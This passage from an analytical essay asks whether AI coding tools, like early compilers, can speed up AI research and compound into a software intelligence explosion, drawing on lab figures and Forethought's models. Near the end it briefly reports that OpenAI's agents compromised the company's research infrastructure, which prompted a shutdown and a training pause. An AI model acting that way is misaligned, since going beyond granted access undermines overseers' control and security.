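At 44 per cent, about the acceptance rate in METR's first trial, the agent saves almost no time. Better agents help a great deal at first, but once they are nearly always right, developers spend most of the remaining time checking their work. Compilers reached the position in the last row. Going from 2.4 to 6 requires the developer to trust the agent enough to stop checking its work.

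Few studies measure review time, and their results differ. In METR's first trial, review by colleagues took about as long with AI as without, so the developers themselves did the additional checking. AI can also help with reviewing. *Dear Diary* cites a study in which pull requests that went through a Copilot review tool spent 19.3 hours less in review on average. Most of that difference must be waiting time, since hardly any reviewer spends 19 hours reading one change, and people may have used the tool on easier changes.

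Anthropic now produces so much code that an engineer who spent an hour a day reading colleagues' code in 2024 would need 45 hours a day to read the same proportion. Either AI does most of the reviewing or much of the code gets less scrutiny than code used to.

*Using LLMs to secure source code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that vulnerabilities in software are now easy to find on a large scale, and that the hard part is confirming that they are real, deciding which matter most and fixing them. Finding vulnerabilities faster therefore makes software safer only as quickly as people fix them. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had told the maintainers of 680 open-source projects about 5,087 vulnerabilities, and knew of 629 that had been fixed, or 12 per cent. The real proportion may be higher because maintainers don't always report a fix, and some had only just been told about the vulnerability.

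### Machine-checked proofs for 123 libraries

One way around the bottleneck is to have a machine do the checking. In formal verification, someone writes an exact specification of what a program must do, then a proof that the program always does it. A proof checker such as Lean's then verifies the proof. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that this suits language models unusually well, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again, so no person needs to read the proof. He would rather have AI prove its code correct than have people review it.

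Until recently, formal verification took too much labour to be practical for most software. The usual example is seL4, the core of an operating system. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), verifying its 8,700 lines of C took 200,000 lines of proof and 20 person-years, or about 435 lines of C per person-year.

In October 2026, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem announced a much larger project. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software with fuzzers (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026).

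A test of that kind can show that a program survived the inputs somebody tried. The project turned such tests into specifications covering every input up to a set size, and Claude then wrote the proofs. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports about 600,000 lines of proof for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. The proofs cover the compiled instructions rather than the source code, so they hold even if the compiler made a mistake. Claude also found hundreds of faults that the earlier testing had missed and prepared repairs for them. One was a memory error in libexpat, a widely used library for reading structured text.

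The proofs contain 900 times as many lines as seL4's, but line counts are as poor a measure of a proof's value as they are of a program's. These proofs establish much less about each program than seL4's do. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that they cover 239 entry points to the libraries, inputs under 64 megabytes and a simplified model of the processor and operating system. Within those limits, the program will finish without crashing, misusing memory or failing one of its own checks. Its output could still be wrong, so a library that decoded every photograph upside down could pass. Claude also proved that one program, the Linux version of the zlib compression method, follows the published standard.

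That was possible because a standard existed. For most software, nobody has written down exactly what the program should do, and a request in ordinary English leaves much of it open. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficulty moves to writing the specification and choosing the right assumptions. They work for a verification firm, so they have an interest in this being true, but it also follows from how proofs work. A checker can confirm only that a program meets its specification. Someone still has to judge whether the specification is what the customer wanted, which Brooks would have called an essential part of the work.

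Developers can therefore rely on proof for much of the checking when the requirement is simple and universal, such as "never crash". But somebody still has to decide how the page that shows members what they owe should treat a payment in progress.

### Compilers and AI tools side by side

AI coding tools have spread among their keenest users at least as fast as FORTRAN did. FORTRAN took about a year to be used for half of the problems at most of the installations IBM surveyed. The Decoder reports that Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of Anthropic's production code before Claude Code came out in February 2025, and more than 80 per cent by the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic makes the tool, however, and adoption elsewhere has been slower. METR estimated in February 2026 that Claude Code wrote about 4 per cent of all commits on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. Anthropic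 reports that the share of GitHub projects with some coding-agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025.

| | Early compilers, mainly FORTRAN | AI coding tools |
|---|---|---|
| Task speed-up | Coding effort 5 to 10 times less at General Motors; cost of a working program probably 2 to 4 times less | From 0.84 on familiar code in early 2025 to 2.3 on one small exercise; measured at 1.04 to 1.2 for late-2025 agents, which is probably too low |
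| Automated share | Coding, some planning and some debugging, which made up most of the cost of a scientific program in the 1950s | Coding, now roughly a tenth to a third of the work, plus an unmeasured part of design, debugging and testing, less the time spent checking |
| Quality of evidence | Users' estimates and a few companies' cost records, with no randomised trials | Randomised trials of tools now out of date; for current tools, mostly self-reports and counts of code |
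| Speed of adoption | Over half of problems at most surveyed installations within a year | From a few per cent to over 80 per cent of production code at Anthropic in under a year and a half; about 4 per cent of GitHub commits from Claude Code by early 2026 |

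## Can automated coding compound AI progress?

Building an AI model takes a lot of programming, so a tool that speeds up programming can also speed up the development of its successor. AlphaEvolve has done this on a small scale by cutting the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1 per cent. Whether such gains compound depends on how much of AI research the tools can take over and how quickly further improvements become harder to find.

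### The limit if AI only writes code

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work of building a leading model into engineering and research. Engineering includes writing code, setting up the computers and overseeing the training, while research includes deciding what to try. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), a report on the company's own use of AI agents, uses a six-phase division by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The phases are deciding what to work on, designing, building code and data sets, running the training and tests, analysing the results, and communicating them. Coding falls mainly under one phase, building code and data sets.

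Neither company says what share of the work is coding, but the formula for overall speed-up gives a limit for any share. If coding is a quarter of AI research, making it instant would make the research at most 1/(1 − 0.25), or about 1.33, times as fast. If coding is half, the limit is twice as fast.

Redwood Research guessed that engineers would become less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90 per cent of their code, because much of the extra code has little value. Doubling coding speed would make AI research 1.14 times as fast if coding is a quarter of the work, and 1.33 times as fast if it is half.

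Repeated improvements to coding tools can't exceed the limit either. Suppose a new model takes 12 months of work, including 3 months of coding, and each model makes coding twice as fast for the team building the next one. The following models take 10.5 months, then 9.75, then about 9.4, and none takes less than 9. Each saving is half the one before, so the gains shrink toward zero, as they do when the feedback factor k is below 1.

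### More experiments than the computers can run

The formula assumes that researchers run the same experiments as before, only sooner, but faster coding also changes which experiments are worth running. Suppose an idea has a one-in-twenty chance of working and would be worth 200 hours of labour if it did. On average it is worth 10 hours, so a researcher who needs 20 hours to code it should drop it. If an agent cuts the coding to 2 hours, the idea becomes worth testing and could lead to a discovery that nobody would otherwise have looked for.

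OpenAI has some evidence that automated coding can compound AI progress. In August 2026, the number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since the company began counting in January 2025. The number rose as use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, increased. But the company also had much more computing power than in 2025, so some of the extra experiments would probably have happened without Codex.

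Limited computing power can also limit the benefit. Suppose a team's computers can run 100 experiments a week, but its researchers can write the code for only 50. If coding becomes twice as fast, the team can run all 100. If coding becomes ten times as fast, the team can prepare 500 experiments but still run only 100. It can pick the most promising 100, but this helps only to the extent that its researchers can tell good ideas from bad ones before testing them.

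OpenAI thinks that computing power may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink, and that the tasks hardest to automate will take up a growing share of researchers' effort.

### If AI did all the research

The limit disappears if AI can do every part of the research, including deciding what to try. Better software then lets the same computers do more research, which produces better software. Whether this loop speeds up or slows down depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find.

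Let A be software efficiency, meaning how much AI work a fixed set of computers can do, and let C be all the research effort so far. Suppose that

A = C^r

where r is the returns to software research: how many times A doubles when C doubles. Suppose also that AI supplies new research effort in proportion to A, so that software twice as efficient does research twice as fast.

To double A, researchers have to multiply C by 2^(1/r). Each doubling of A therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the last. But the AI now works twice as fast, so the time it takes, compared with the last doubling, is

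2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^−(1 − 1/r).

| r | New research needed, compared with the last doubling | Time needed, compared with the last doubling | Fifth doubling, if the first takes 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.38 times | 1.19 times | 200 days |
| 1 | 2 times | The same | 100 days |
| 1.2 | 1.78 times | 0.89 times | 63 days |
| 3 | 1.26 times | 0.63 times | 16 days |

In every row, improvements get harder to find. The outcome depends on whether this difficulty grows faster than the supply of research. The threshold is r = 1, like k = 1 in the 2008 exchange about self-improving tools.

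When r is above 1, the formula's doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period, about 920 days at r = 1.2. Software can't improve without limit on fixed hardware, so r must fall below 1 at some point.

When r is below 1, progress slows but can still be fast for a while. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, gives an example in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) in which r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month. Each later doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the one before, yet software improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year. Forethought uses "software intelligence explosion" only when r is above 1 and progress keeps accelerating.

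### What r has been in the past

Researchers can estimate r from past human research by comparing how fast software improved with how fast research effort grew. If both grew at steady rates, r is roughly the first rate divided by the second. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) review this method and several more careful ones in *Estimating Idea Production*. Their main software example is chess, where they estimate r at 0.825 using Stockfish, a free program whose developers have kept reducing the computing power it needs to play at a given level. Forethought's March 2025 paper lists Epoch AI's central estimates for other kinds of software.

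| Software | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Chess programs | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, by the amount of data needed | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logical satisfiability problems | 3.5 |

Most of these are above 1, but the estimates are imprecise. For image recognition, which Forethought considers the most relevant, the 5th to 95th percentile range is 0.8 to 2.4. That range assumes the number of researchers is the right measure of effort, which it may not be.

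Erdil and colleagues explain why estimates of r depend so much on how research effort is measured. For chess, one could count only the people who work on the leading programs, or everyone who researches game-playing software. In a young field the narrow count can grow much faster because it starts from a smaller number. If efficiency grows by 30 per cent a year, the narrow count by 40 and the broad count by 15, r is 0.75 using the narrow count and 2 using the broad one. Researchers can seldom tell from the data which count is better. Often no measure of research effort predicts progress significantly better than assuming that effort makes no difference.

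Another difficulty is that researchers have had more computing power almost every year, which has let them run more experiments. If some of the progress came from those extra experiments, an estimate that counts only people overstates the researchers' contribution.

Forethought also made a rough estimate of r for algorithms in general. It took the median improvement that Sherry and Thompson found for inputs of a billion items, 28 per cent a year, and divided it by growth of about 7 per cent a year in the number of US programmers and computer science graduates, which gives an r of 4. For inputs of a thousand items, Sherry and Thompson's median is 6 per cent, which gives an r of 0.86. Forethought chose the large inputs because AI uses large data sets, and it warned against giving the result much weight. Even so, the estimate is weak evidence about AI research because it depends so heavily on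 the size of the problem.

The March paper's guess from all this evidence was that r was between 1 and 4 while computing power was growing, and between about 0.5 and 2 if it stayed fixed.

### From 1.4 to 1.2

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (August 2025) gives a narrower estimate, with a median of 1.2. It starts from the figure for image recognition and adjusts it five times.

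| Reason for the adjustment | Change | r afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point: image recognition | | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes AI more capable | × 2 | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after their main training | × 1.45 | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | × 0.75 | 3 |
| Researchers can't look for easy gains on ever larger hardware | × 9/16 | 1.7 |
| Improvements get harder to find by 2030 | − 0.5 | 1.2 |

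The adjustments are larger than the gap between the result and 1, so a modest change to any of them can reverse the conclusion. For the first adjustment, Forethought cites small machine-learning experiments that suggest a factor of 1.7 and studies of human productivity that suggest 2.5. It gives more weight to the experiments but settles on 2. Using 1.7 and keeping the other steps the same gives an r of about 1.02, and progress would hardly accelerate. Forethought's range for r is 0.4 to 3.6, which it obtained by dividing and multiplying the median by three.

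The August paper also changes the formula, because doubling the number of researchers working at the same time doesn't double the pace of discovery. They duplicate each other's work and share the same computers. Forethought allows for this by multiplying the exponent by 0.3 in its median case. Each doubling then takes 2^(0.3 × (1/1.2 − 1)), or about 0.97 times as long as the last, instead of 0.89. After ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement, the doubling time would have fallen by only about 30 per cent.

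Forethought expects fast progress mainly because of the initial speed-up when AI takes over from people, which accounts for most of the gain in its median case, rather than because of feedback. It assumes that 30 AI systems replace each human researcher and that each thinks 30 times as fast. It estimates that software would then improve 2 to 32 times as fast as it did between 2020 and 2024, with a median of 8. That would be a very large one-time gain in the speed of research, rather than a compounding one.

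From these assumptions, Forethought estimates about a 60 per cent chance of more than three years of AI progress in a single year, and about a 20 per cent chance of more than ten years' progress. It bases the size of the initial jump partly on estimates from five AI researchers, which ranged from 2 to 20 times for AI progress as a whole. It also assumes that software could still improve by a factor of between a million and ten million billion before reaching its limits, and calls this a massive uncertainty. Forethought says readers should not trust its exact numbers.

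### Can more researchers make up for scarce computers?

Forethought assumes in its model that extra research labour can partly make up for a fixed supply of computing power. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is above 1, the two inputs are substitutes, and a laboratory with plenty of one can manage with little of the other. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer one limits output.

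If labour and computing power matter equally, and AI multiplies labour by 100 while computing power stays the same, the standard economic formula gives the following growth in effective research effort.

| σ | Effect of 100 times as much labour | Effect of unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 10 times | No limit |
| 2 | 30 times | No limit |

Forethought assumes σ is exactly 1. If σ is 0.5, even an unlimited number of AI researchers could at most double research effort, and progress would slow down whatever r had been in the past.

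Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ, which describes how easily computing power and employees can substitute for each other, at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how much computing power each company used per employee as the price of computing fell relative to wages. If companies respond to cheaper computing by using much more of it per employee, the two are probably substitutes.

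The first version of the model counts raw computing power and gives a σ of 2.58. This means a 1 per cent rise in wages relative to the price of computing went with about 2.6 per cent more computing power per employee. By that estimate, abundant AI labour could make up for a shortage of computers.

The second version counts the experiments a company could run on models nearly as large as its largest. Those models grew so fast that the cost of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even though computing became cheaper. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on experiments, probably because they couldn't replace them with labour. In this version σ is −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

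The same data thus support opposite conclusions, depending on whether progress requires large experiments. There are also only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for the computing power used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the company used for training, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption weakens the second version most, because it fixes the number of large experiments in advance. They acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong for this reason.

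The first version's estimate is also sensitive to how the price of computing is calculated. When Whitfill and Wu calculated it differently, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe the result as qualitatively similar, but a value below 1 indicates complements rather than substitutes, although 0.89 is too close to 1 to be sure. The paper is more useful for showing what to measure than for its estimates.

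Forethought gives several reasons to think that small experiments could be enough. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. With more efficient software, an experiment of a given size also needs less computing power, and automated researchers could catch faults before a run and stop hopeless runs early. Forethought also cites interviews in which human AI researchers thought that having a tenth of the computing power would slow them down by only 40 per cent. That figure is a guess, and none of them is known to have tried working with such a cut. Some ideas that work in small models also fail in large ones.

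Training time is a separate obstacle. The largest models train for months, so a laboratory might have to wait for each generation before it could build the next. Forethought replies that better software can shorten training as well. If efficiency improves thirtyfold, a company could use a factor of 3 to shorten training and the remaining factor of 10 to train a larger model. Training time would then delay an acceleration rather than prevent it, although efficiency gains used to shorten training can't also be used to make the next model larger.

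### What Anthropic and OpenAI report

Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The company's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents this share as one of three measures that would let outsiders track how far AI is building its own successors.

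"Led" means that Claude could do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the figures, describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, internal messages and other documents, and sorted them into several hundred categories. Claude investigated how people did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded how much of it AI did. No category was fully automated, but AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90 per cent of the work.

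If the work that Claude led took people no time and the rest took as long as before, the company's research would go 1/(1 − 0.26), or 1.35, times as fast. The true figure could be lower, because people still supervise that work, or higher, because AI also speeds up the tasks on which it only collaborates. The estimate also depends on a Claude model's judgement of Claude's contribution. A consistent bias in that judgement would distort the 26 per cent figure more than the trend, so the rise since February is more convincing.

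OpenAI found that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human labour. If an agent's day were worth as much as a person's, the organisation would have 4.1 times as much research labour as its people alone provide. In Forethought's median case, that increase in parallel labour would make software progress only about 1.5 times as fast (4.1 to the power 0.3). An agent's day is often worth less than a person's, since people had to step in at least once in more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

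The second instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46 per cent of the tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but failed at 75 per cent of those that involved writing code for inference (running finished models for users).

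Doubling an agent's success rate can more than double the time it saves. If a task takes three hours by hand, an attempt with an agent takes half an hour of a person's time, and people redo every failure from scratch, a 23 per cent success rate makes the work only 1.07 times as fast, while a 46 per cent rate makes it 1.4 times as fast.

None of these figures measures how much faster AI itself is improving. Anthropic has estimated that AI would double the overall pace of progress only if it raised productivity by about ten times as much as the company observes. The estimated gain from Anthropic's Mythos model is 4x, so ten times as much would be about 40x. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes Anthropic's estimate, with a guess that AI progress would double if researchers worked only about 5 times as fast.

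Forethought's August model gives an answer between the two. In its median case, the pace of software progress grows as the square root of researchers' speed, and software accounts for half of all AI progress. To double the overall pace of AI progress while computing power grows as before, software would have to improve 3 times as fast, so researchers would have to work 9 times as fast. By the same formula, a real fourfold gain in researchers' speed would make AI progress 1.5 times as fast overall. The range from 5 to 40 shows how little anyone knows about how researchers' speed affects the pace of progress.

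AI progress did speed up, but the timing isn't evidence that automated coding caused it. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on an index that combines many tests began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024. Claude Code came out ten months later. Epoch AI notes that the change roughly coincided with the rise of models that reason step by step and with more training by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. These new methods and uses of computing power could have produced the acceleration without help from coding tools.

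### How far the comparison with compilers holds

People still decide what to build, which is the strongest reason to expect AI to follow the pattern of compilers. Engineers who used FORTRAN made that decision themselves, and at OpenAI people still set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to train a larger model. Very little of what the company's AI agents wrote in 2026 was high-level planning, although use of the agents grew in every phase of research. If this continues, AI will bring a large gain in each kind of work it takes over, and progress will then depend on the work that remains.

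Supporters of the comparison can also point out that people have underestimated before how much work new tools would leave. FORTRAN's designers and the sellers of code generators promised more than their tools delivered. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports a November 2026 test in which six models attempted real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard it sets for its employees, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead its index of AI capabilities. So a model can do very well on capability tests and still leave an employer with a good deal to do.

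But compilers had less potential to compound than AI does, because a better compiler translates better without taking over other stages of the work. LLVM optimises far more thoroughly than the FORTRAN compiler of 1957, yet both need somebody to write out the steps. The automated share of the work, f, therefore stayed roughly where the first compiler put it, and later compilers had less and less left to save. A better AI model can raise f as well as the task speed-up, s. Anthropic's figures suggest that this happened within six months, as Claude went from leading almost none of the company's research work to leading about a quarter.

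AI also hasn't taken over the stages in the order that the history of compilers would suggest. In the results Udinmwen gives, OpenAI's agents did well at monitoring training runs, which no compiler could do, and badly at one demanding kind of coding. The coding-only limit of 1.33 or 2, though calculated correctly, is therefore a poor forecast for agents.

The closer f gets to 100 per cent, the more each further increase raises the limit on overall speed-up. Raising f from 26 to 50 per cent lifts the limit from 1.35 to 2, while raising it from 90 to 95 per cent lifts it from 10 to 20. The limit disappears only at 100 per cent. If AI can do everything except choose which ideas deserve a large experiment, and that choice takes 5 per cent of researchers' time, research can go at most 20 times as fast. That would be a far bigger gain than FORTRAN's, but still a one-time gain.

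Could AI take over that choice too? The minimum-spanning-tree result shows that a model can supply the main ideas of a discovery. But the problem was decades old, and mathematicians could check the proof. A researcher who chooses a training method for the next large model may have to wait months to learn whether it worked, and even then can't know what another method would have achieved. An AI that learns from its successes therefore has far fewer examples of such choices than of proofs that can be checked.

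People may also slow the research down on purpose. Forethought's forecasts assume that humans cause no delays, not even pauses to check that the AI is safe.

OpenAI's experience in 2026 casts doubt on that assumption. On 20 July the company temporarily shut down a service it used for training, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. But when new security rules restricted work on its Astra model in August, researchers shifted about 85 per cent of the computing it lost onto other models within a week.

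Even full automation would not guarantee compounding. In 2008, Yudkowsky objected to Engelbart's plan because the tools helped with too little of the toolmaker's work. That objection would not apply to an AI that did all of the work, but the AI's research could still slow down if r were below 1 or if large experiments remained scarce. Compilers provide no evidence about those conditions, because none came close to doing all the work of building the next one.
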